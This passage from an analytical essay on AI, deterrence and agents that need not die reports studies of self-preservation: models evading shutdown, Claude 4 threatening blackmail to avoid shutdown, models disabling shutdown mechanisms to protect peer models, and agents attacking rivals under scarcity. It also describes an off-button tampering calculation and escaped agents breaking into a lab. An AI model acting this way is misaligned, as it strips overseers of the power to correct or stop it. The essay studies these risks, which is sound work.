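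Advanced AI might also undermine nuclear deterrence. Some analysts worry that it could locate submarines and mobile launchers or design a missile defence that nothing gets through. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that states usually modify their strategic weapons very slowly, so a fast-moving rival might find new weaknesses before they had fixed the old ones. It considers it safer to have a wide variety of ways to retaliate, but warns that this could provoke an arms race. States that fear losing the ability to retaliate may act more rashly in a crisis, even if their fears are mistaken. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An automated system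 with milliseconds to respond might not leave time for that judgment.

### Why shared ruin may not stop a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that people or agents can have reason to keep racing even if losing control could kill everyone, including the winner. In a simplified version of the argument with invented numbers, two developers are racing to release a superintelligence. Whoever releases it first gains 100 if it is safe, but there is a 20% chance that it ruins both developers, in which case each loses D. A developer that goes first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2D. If it lets its rival go first, it can expect −0.2D. Going first is better by 80 however large D is, because the developer bears the same risk either way.

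The cancellation assumes that the rival will release its system regardless and that this system is just as dangerous. If waiting meant that nobody released a system, waiting would be worth 0, and going first would be a mistake whenever D exceeded 400. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can stably hold back if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. He says their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way. He expects even a serious accident to change little, because the winner would still take everything. That conclusion seems too firm, since an accident could convince each developer that the other will stop.

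### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A racer that isn't deterred by the risk of shared ruin might be deterred by a loss that falls on it alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence between states that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb the data centres.

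MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which each side could destroy the other in retaliation, but MAIM relies on pre-emption. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Saboteurs don't have to wait for an attack, and the threat of sabotage can work even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

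Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on steps of escalation, so that a rival receives warnings before anyone bombs it. The threat would apply especially to AI systems that develop their successors without human involvement. They also ask states not to fortify their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Each side would stay open to attack to reassure the other, as with the limits on missile defence. Staying open to attack is easy at present, they argue, because leading projects need enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide underground, and security at most laboratories is lax.

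Critics at the research organisation RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, objected that sabotage would leave a state little worse off than giving up, since it loses the programme either way. A state with some chance of escaping sabotage might therefore race anyway. For example, if a project costs 10, success is worth 100 and sabotage works 80% of the time, racing gains the state 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average. Racing stops being worthwhile only if sabotage works more than 90% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a state down by forcing it to spend on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of the claim that MAIM would slow states down, but it gives weaker support to the claim that MAIM would deter them from racing.

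David Abecassis argues that rivals might not have time to react, because superintelligence could follow within days or weeks once AI systems improve themselves without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if necessary. Nobody has observed such a process, so the projections can't settle how long it would take. The forum post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM never settles into an equilibrium, a situation in which no party gains by changing its plans alone, and that the uncertainty invites miscalculation. Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity can help. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly where the limit lies, and no rival has tested that limit by taking down the power grid.

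In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but they expect it to slow AI development, not halt it permanently. They also fear that if AI projects became hard to sabotage, states would have to threaten missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. In a later paper with Rendall, they doubt that either the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. Iran, by contrast, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond to an attack. But they think a state might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

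*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could show rivals that it would not trample them even if AI gave it the power to do so. Complete trust might not be necessary, because a modest increase in rivals' confidence could keep them from starting a preventive war. Likewise, in the invented game, peace holds as long as q stays below the limit. But a promise of restraint is hard to believe from a state that will soon be unstoppable, and recent American rhetoric hasn't helped. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim from September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

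Among agents, MAIM would have an additional weakness, because an accident could look like sabotage. OpenAI needed days to conclude that its own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack. If agents escaped from a test in the same way and broke into a foreign AI laboratory, the laboratory's government might think the break-in was deliberate and move to the next step of escalation.

### Prevention instead of punishment

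Some laws already apply before anyone is hurt. A drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine, and inspectors visit nuclear power stations that have never had an accident. Similar rules for AI could include inspections of data centres, licences for training or running powerful agents, and limits on agents' capabilities.

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs duties along with the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. These duties would forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would also require it to keep records of its computing use and give regulators copies of its internal parameters. Fines based on damage would be useless, because a breach might not have caused any yet. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how much the breach helped the AI become ungovernable, though they warn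 that excessive penalties could make ordinary trade impossible.

The threat of liability could also deter carelessness in advance, at least by a human developer. Tan concedes that no court could collect damages after an existential catastrophe. But a developer can't know beforehand whether a failure would be existential or terrible but survivable, and courts could still award damages after a survivable one. Since the same carelessness might cause either, the prospect of paying damages could help prevent both. How well this works depends on how many failures would be survivable and whether the developer could pay. Tan also proposes that the winner share its prize. In the simplified race, giving half to the loser would remove the 80-point advantage of going first. But a winner with overwhelming power could refuse to share, so this agreement too may be impossible to enforce.

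Rules meant to prevent attacks will also catch innocent parties. Suppose 10 of 10,000 agents are preparing an attack, and a test detects 99% of dangerous agents but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The test will flag about 10 dangerous agents and 100 harmless ones. If inspectors shut down all 110, more than 90% of them will have done nothing wrong, and the remaining agents will have more reason to fear being shut down too. If inspectors wait for better evidence, the dangerous agents may attack first.

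Inspection can even weaken the peace by revealing where an agent keeps its backups. An attacker who learned those locations could destroy all the backups at once. Nuclear inspectors avoid the same problem by counting submarines without tracking them at sea. AI inspectors might certify that an agent has a protected backup without learning its location, though this would make it harder to rule out secret copies.

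How much privacy humans lose would depend on how much hardware a dangerous project needs. As long as it takes a data centre costing billions, inspectors can watch a few companies and leave everyone else alone. If better methods made the same project possible on a few ordinary computers, inspectors would have to monitor private homes and offices to offer the same protection. Salib and Goldstein oppose comprehensive privacy rights for AIs, because an AI could use them to hide new abilities. But the records of AI agents would also reveal the private lives of many people they work for.

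An authority that could stop any agent within minutes could also strike first against all of them. Fearful agents might attack before the authority was ready, and anyone who seized control of it would need little else to take power. Dividing control would reduce that danger, but it could also delay a necessary shutdown. Suppose three officials each hold a key, and each has a 90% chance of approving a justified shutdown in time and a 10% chance of approving a wrongful one. If all three must agree, only 73% of justified shutdowns go ahead, along with 0.1% of wrongful ones. If only two must agree, the figures are about 97% and 3%. These figures assume that the officials judge independently, but a capable agent would try to deceive all three with the same false evidence.

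## What changes when agents need not die?

When three officials turn their keys to shut down a dangerous agent, its loss depends on whether somebody restarts it from a stored copy or installs a new agent with the same goals the next morning. A person who dies cannot be restarted. Hobbes and Hart both assumed that most people want to go on living, and many human institutions also rely on death to end reigns, divide fortunes and replace one generation with another.

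### Four kinds of immortality

An agent is ageless if it doesn't wear out. Software can run for as long as somebody replaces the hardware and supplies power, though an attack or deletion can still end it. An ageless agent with a 0.1% chance of being destroyed each year would last 1,000 years on average, not for ever.

Copies offer better protection to an agent that counts a copy's survival as its own, though not every agent would.

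An agent's goals can also outlive the agent. If the hospital group retires its drug-designing agent and installs a better one with the same aim, the research goes on even if nothing of the old program remains.

Humans might also stop ageing if medicine learned to repair the damage ageing does to the body. They would still have no backups, and a person who expected to live another thousand years would have far more to lose in a war than one who expected to live another thirty.

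### Which kind would an agent fight for?

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, argues that an AI agent can resist shutdown without a survival instinct. It only needs a goal, some tools and enough awareness of its situation to work out that it will achieve less if somebody switches it off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful.

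On this account, how hard an agent resists depends on what would follow the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem about this proved by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In an example with invented numbers, the hospital's agent values continuing to run at 10 and a shutdown at 4, and there is a 50% chance that humans will press its off-button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it can reduce the chance to 10% by tampering, its expected value rises to 9.4, so it tampers. But if the hospital plans to install a successor that will do the same research better, the agent might value a shutdown at 12, and it would then do best to press the button itself.

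An agent like this would fight for its goals rather than to keep its own program running. It would accept a successor that pursued those goals well, but resist retraining that gave it a different aim, even if the developer promised to keep it running forever. An agent that valued its own existence for its own sake would accept retraining on those terms and resist being replaced.

Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes and is indifferent to whether it tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad points out that an agent's preferences might instead depend on what people ask of it. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. An agent may also have many goals, including respect for human wishes, and staying switched on could serve one of them while damaging the rest. Thorstad thinks the usual argument needs further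 assumptions about what agents want before it can show that they would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to a catastrophe. That seems right, but it would offer little reassurance if developers couldn't tell what a particular agent wanted.

### Do current models resist?

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When they were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs.

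A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted because it was unclear which instruction came first. When the team gave three models a clear order of priority and told them exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared, even when the models learned that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad adds that Schlatter's experiment was one study of one harmless task, and that the stubborn resistance came mostly from one model.

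These are good reasons to doubt that the models had a survival instinct. They are weaker evidence against Chin's explanation, since a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is already treating survival as a means to an end. Clear instructions removed the problem here because the researchers knew which conflict to mention. An agent working on the grid for years would face conflicts that nobody had anticipated.

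In another test, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. But Elstner, summarising a study he worked on, reports that such behaviour is very rare without special prompting. The study gave agents chances to scheme in four realistic settings, for example to preserve themselves or gain resources. Without such prompting, the highest rate of scheming was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompts designed to encourage independence and pursuing goals could produce high rates, but prompts with wording from commercial agents rarely did.

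Replacing an AI system differs from shutting it down because the work continues. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether to replace an installed AI system with a slightly better candidate. Each model judged 1,000 invented scenarios twice, once as the installed system and once as the candidate. The researchers counted a model as biased whenever it defended the installed system in the first role but recommended the candidate in the second, on identical evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 3.5% of scenarios and a version of Grok 4 Fast in 77.7%. Thirteen of the models did it in more than 40%.

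The description of the successor made a difference. In further tests on two versions of one model, Qwen3-30B, resistance fell when the prompt called the candidate a fine-tuned version of the old system, meaning the same model with some extra training. It rose when the prompt mentioned a competitor:

| Prompt | Standard version | Version that reasons at length |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 76.6% | 33.2% |
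| Successor is a fine-tuned version | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Comparison with a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |

When the trials used real product names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of them but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. This suggests that some models treat a related successor as a partial continuation of themselves. The evidence about motives is weak, though, because the models only gave advice, and a model that argued for whichever side it was assigned, as a lawyer does for a client, would also look biased on this test. A low bias score doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by systems with worse results than its own.

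Models may also protect each other. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Kahn reports on experiments by a team at two Californian universities, led by Dawn Song. The team gave models routine tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another model's shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model before. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another model, compared with 1% when it didn't. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the team's own account, reports the behaviour in all eight models it covers, even towards uncooperative peers.

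Prompts that stressed the importance of completing a task might have explained earlier results, but Song told Kahn that hers didn't stress it. She doesn't know what caused the behaviour. The models may have been playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, or applying what they had learned about avoiding harm too widely. Whatever the cause, the behaviour matters for any plan in which agents report rogue agents to humans. An agent that would otherwise report a theft might keep quiet if it expected the thief to be deleted as a result.

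Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. They found two studies on whether an AI can copy itself to other machines without help, and the results conflicted. No study in the review was a strong basis for predicting what models would do in real use. Better evidence may be hard to get, because a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour would itself be dangerous.

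### Keeping retired models

If some agents resist because they expect deletion, developers could promise not to delete them. Kahn reports that Anthropic makes such a promise in its constitution for Claude. The company has committed to trying to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of models it no longer offers, and to looking for ways to do so even if Anthropic ceases to exist.

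Storing a model costs much less than running it, so this is an inexpensive concession if it works. That depends on what the agent wants. The promise would mean little to an agent that only wanted to discover drugs, because a stored model doesn't do anything. It would mean more to an agent that valued its own existence and hoped somebody would run it again. Such an agent would also have to believe that the company, or whoever took over its computers, would keep the promise for decades.

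Kahn suggests that the promise might inadvertently give Claude the idea that preventing the deletion of models is an important goal, although the constitution doesn't tell Claude to protect copies of itself or other models. A thief could also steal the stored weights, or a rogue agent could restart them. A developer could reduce these risks by keeping the weights offline and requiring several people to approve a restart.

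### Patience can protect peace or undermine it

An agent that expects to exist for a long time has reason to care about the distant future. Its discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a payment of 100 next year is worth 90 now. An agent that cares only about its own future and sees a 20% chance each year that its owner will delete it can't have a δ above 0.8. An agent that trusts a successor to pursue its goals could be much more patient, even if it expects to be deleted soon.

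Patience is usually good for cooperation. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma every year, with payoffs borrowed from Salib and Goldstein's model of humans and AIs. Each gets 3,000 if both keep the peace and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets 0. Each agent keeps the peace until the other attacks, and then attacks every year from then on. Permanent peace is worth 3,000/(1 − δ) to each. An attacker gets 5,000 this year and 1,000 in every later year, so keeping the peace is at least as good whenever

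3,000/(1 − δ) ≥ 5,000 + 1,000δ/(1 − δ),

which means whenever δ is at least 0.5.

This requires a victim who survives to retaliate. The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas argued in 2000 that a long view can make war more attractive when victory brings a lasting advantage. Take two evenly matched agents that share processors worth 100 a year. In peace, each gets 50 but spends 10 on arming itself, which leaves 40. A war would destroy 80 of this year's 100 and eliminate the loser. The winner would take the remaining 20 this year and the full 100 in every later year, with nobody left to arm against. War is therefore worth 10 to each agent on average this year and 50 a year afterwards. It pays whenever

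10 + 50δ/(1 − δ) > 40/(1 − δ),

which means whenever δ is above 0.75. An agent with a δ of 0.6 would keep the peace in both examples. One with a δ of 0.95 would keep it where the victim can retaliate and fight where the victim can't.

The limit of 0.75 depends on how much the agents spend on arms during peace. If a treaty halved that spending, the limit would rise to 0.875, and if neither agent needed arms at all, war would never be worthwhile. Hidden copies also discourage war, because an agent, unlike a human, could return from a backup after losing. If the loser returned after one year and restored the old balance, the war would settle nothing and each agent would lose 30 on average.

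The calculation also treats an even chance of 100 or nothing as equal to a certain 50. An agent that mainly wanted to go on existing might be more cautious. If it valued income by its square root, an income of 40 would be worth about 6.3 to it and an even chance of 100 or nothing would be worth 5, so it would prefer peace however patient it was. An agent that wanted as many processors as possible would have no reason for this caution.

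A short life can make humans reckless in a different way. Suppose an elderly ruler expects to live another ten years, and a rushed AI project has an 80% chance of giving him 500 more years and a 20% chance of killing everyone. Rushing gives him an expected 400 more years. A safer project that takes two decades would come too late for him, though his grandchildren would be much better off with it.

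### What institutions owe to death

Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and three years later the country adopted a democratic constitution. Opponents of an ageless dictator could not count on his death to provide such an opening. But agelessness would spare a country disputes over succession, which have also been dangerous. The death of a childless Spanish king in 1700 led to a war that lasted more than a decade.

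Term limits let a constitution replace rulers without waiting for them to die. Since 1951, the US Constitution has barred anyone from being elected president more than twice. Term limits rely on the successor being a different person with somewhat different aims. But an agent that left the post of grid operator could hand it to a copy of itself or to a new model with the same goals. The rule would have to exclude a set of goals as well as an individual, and officials would need a reliable way to compare two agents' goals.

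The US Constitution lets federal judges serve for life if they behave well. For human judges that means a few decades, but appointing one ageless judge could settle the direction of a court for centuries.

Death also breaks up fortunes, since heirs divide them, spend them and pay tax on them. Suppose an ageless agent owns 1% of all wealth, and its holdings grow by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 3%. It would own nearly 7% after a century and 47% after two, though no single year's gain would look alarming. English common law also ties some property rights to human lifespans. Its traditional rule against perpetuities cancels certain gifts unless they are sure to take effect within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the donor made them. If an ageless agent counted as that person, the 21 years might never begin.

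Legal systems have already dealt with owners that don't die. In 1279 Edward I restricted transfers of land to the Church, partly because lords collected dues when a landholder died, and the Church never died. Corporations can also legally exist forever, but most fail or are bought within a human lifetime. Their plans also change as managers retire, shareholders sell, and new people take over. A corporation run by AIs with fixed goals could lose these sources of change, although competitors might still put it out of business.

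One old solution was to make a corporation's existence temporary. The first Bank of the United States received a twenty-year charter in 1791 and closed in 1811 after Congress refused to renew it. A state could license powerful agents in the same way, requiring each one to show every few years that it deserved to continue. Congress succeeded because the bank had no means of defying it. If an agent became stronger than the licensing authority before its license expired, the authority could not enforce the expiry date.

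### Goals that never change

Even when institutions outlast their founders, new generations usually change what they do. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could instead pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that such stability would be feasible but do not claim that it is likely.

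Developers could store a detailed record of an institution's goals, or a whole artificial mind that embodies them. Digital error correction would repair damaged data, and copies in many places would protect the record against accidents.

AI systems would then pursue those goals. They might drift as they learned, so for important decisions the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. It could also ask several copies and follow the majority. If each of three copies had an independent 1% chance of having drifted, the chance that at least two had drifted would be about 0.03%. A majority vote wouldn't help if the same experience made all three drift in the same way. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a very conservative institution could avoid such experiences altogether, in the extreme case by halting progress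 in philosophy or technology.

Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Finnveden and his co-authors assume it has uncontested economic and military power, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop any rival from growing. They also assume that developers learn to give AI the goals they intend, which developers can't yet do reliably. They expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge if developers never learn this but keep building more capable systems.

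In a multipolar outcome, no single agent dominates the others, so each could preserve its own goals perfectly and still lose a war. But several agents might agree to protect one another's goals, and together they could be as hard to remove as a single ruler. Such an agreement could preserve a ban on weapons of mass destruction or a guarantee of land for humans, but it could also preserve a division of property that left humans with almost nothing.

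Fixed goals would make some promises more reliable, such as a promise by the hospital's agent to share the data centre after its upgrade. But a mistake in the deal would last as long as the deal. A treaty with regular reviews would be safer, provided the review rules didn't let the strongest party rewrite everything.

Human life extension could also contribute to lock-in. Finnveden and his co-authors list human immortality among the conditions that might stabilise a society's values without anyone planning it, because new generations would no longer replace old ones. Ageless voters could still change their minds, but a young person with a new idea might have to persuade people who had held the opposite view for 300 years.

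### A built-in lifespan

Developers could try to restore some of the effects of death by giving AIs a built-in lifespan. Code that the agent can't alter would switch it off permanently on a fixed date or after a certain number of operations. Even a tyrannical agent would then end. If AIs had moral standing, a limited life would also free humans from a duty to supply them with power and repairs forever.

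A fixed end date undermines cooperation. If two agents know that both will end on the same day, neither can punish the other for cheating on that day, so both will cheat. Nothing they do the day before can change this, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. A random end date avoids this problem. Agents that care only about their own future, and discount it only for the risk of ending, would keep the peace in both examples of patience if that risk were between 25% and 50% a year. They would then last two to four years on average, which is a short time for an agent that has to run a power grid.

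A programmed lifespan would not restrain an agent that cared more about its goals than about itself. The agent could build a successor without a time limit, copy itself without the lifespan code, or persuade someone to remove the code. As its end approached, it might even have a reason to seize power while it still could.

The moral objections depend on whether an AI's life can matter for its own sake, which nobody has settled. If it can, a designer who gives an agent a limited lifespan causes an avoidable death. Most people would condemn a doctor who altered an embryo so that the child would live for 40 years instead of 80. The designer might reply that the mortal agent is a different agent, which would not otherwise have existed, so the lifespan makes nobody worse off. This reply is hard to accept when the lifespan is a small addition to a finished program.

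Some philosophers have argued that endless life would be bad for those who lived it. Viktor Frankl thought that people who never died could put everything off, and Bernard Williams thought they would eventually run out of reasons to go on and become bored. Software might not tend to procrastinate or get bored, and an ageless agent that tired of existing could ask someone to end its life. The case for a built-in lifespan therefore rests mainly on human safety, and an agent with moral standing could object that humans were using its life for their own ends. If only some agents had limited lifespans, they would also have a grievance against the others.

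Limiting how long an agent may hold power seems better than limiting how long it may exist. The grid operator's agent could serve for five years and then go into storage, or move to work that gave it no control over anyone. This would avoid most of the moral objections, but officials would still have to make sure its replacement wasn't the same agent under a new name.

### Is there room for everyone to live for ever?

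Agents that never die will keep needing electricity and hardware. If the grid supplies 100 units of power and each agent needs 5 to keep running, ten agents use only half the supply. They may quarrel over the other 50 units, but none has to eliminate another to survive. If their number doubled every year, however, they would need the whole supply after one year and twice the supply after two, so they could not all keep running. A limit on copying would then protect the existing agents as well as humans.

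Fuel that nobody can replace is closer to a zero-sum prize, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose 1,000 units remain and a running agent burns one a year. One agent alone could run for 1,000 years, while two with equal shares could run for 500 years each. But a war would also burn fuel, so although each agent wants a larger share, both have an interest in not wasting it.

Some language models have attacked other agents when a simulation left them too little energy to survive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents in a simple world where they lost energy at every step and died when it ran out. Agents often shared energy when it was plentiful. In another test, two agents stood next to each other with little energy and no way to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, but five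 other models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials, and the models are now old. The results still show that scarcity alone didn't determine what an agent did.

If there is only enough power to run one software agent, two agents can take turns, because a paused program loses nothing while it waits. Humans don't have this option. The paused agent has to trust the other to restart it, so the arrangement needs an outside enforcer or a long series of short turns. Agents could also run more slowly to make the power last.

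Two ageless agents in a dispute over a power station might reasonably leave it idle for fifty years while they negotiated. People need food and warmth every day, and can't sleep through a shortage that lasts for years. If a city depended on the station, its residents would need a say in the negotiations, or a right to electricity in the meantime.
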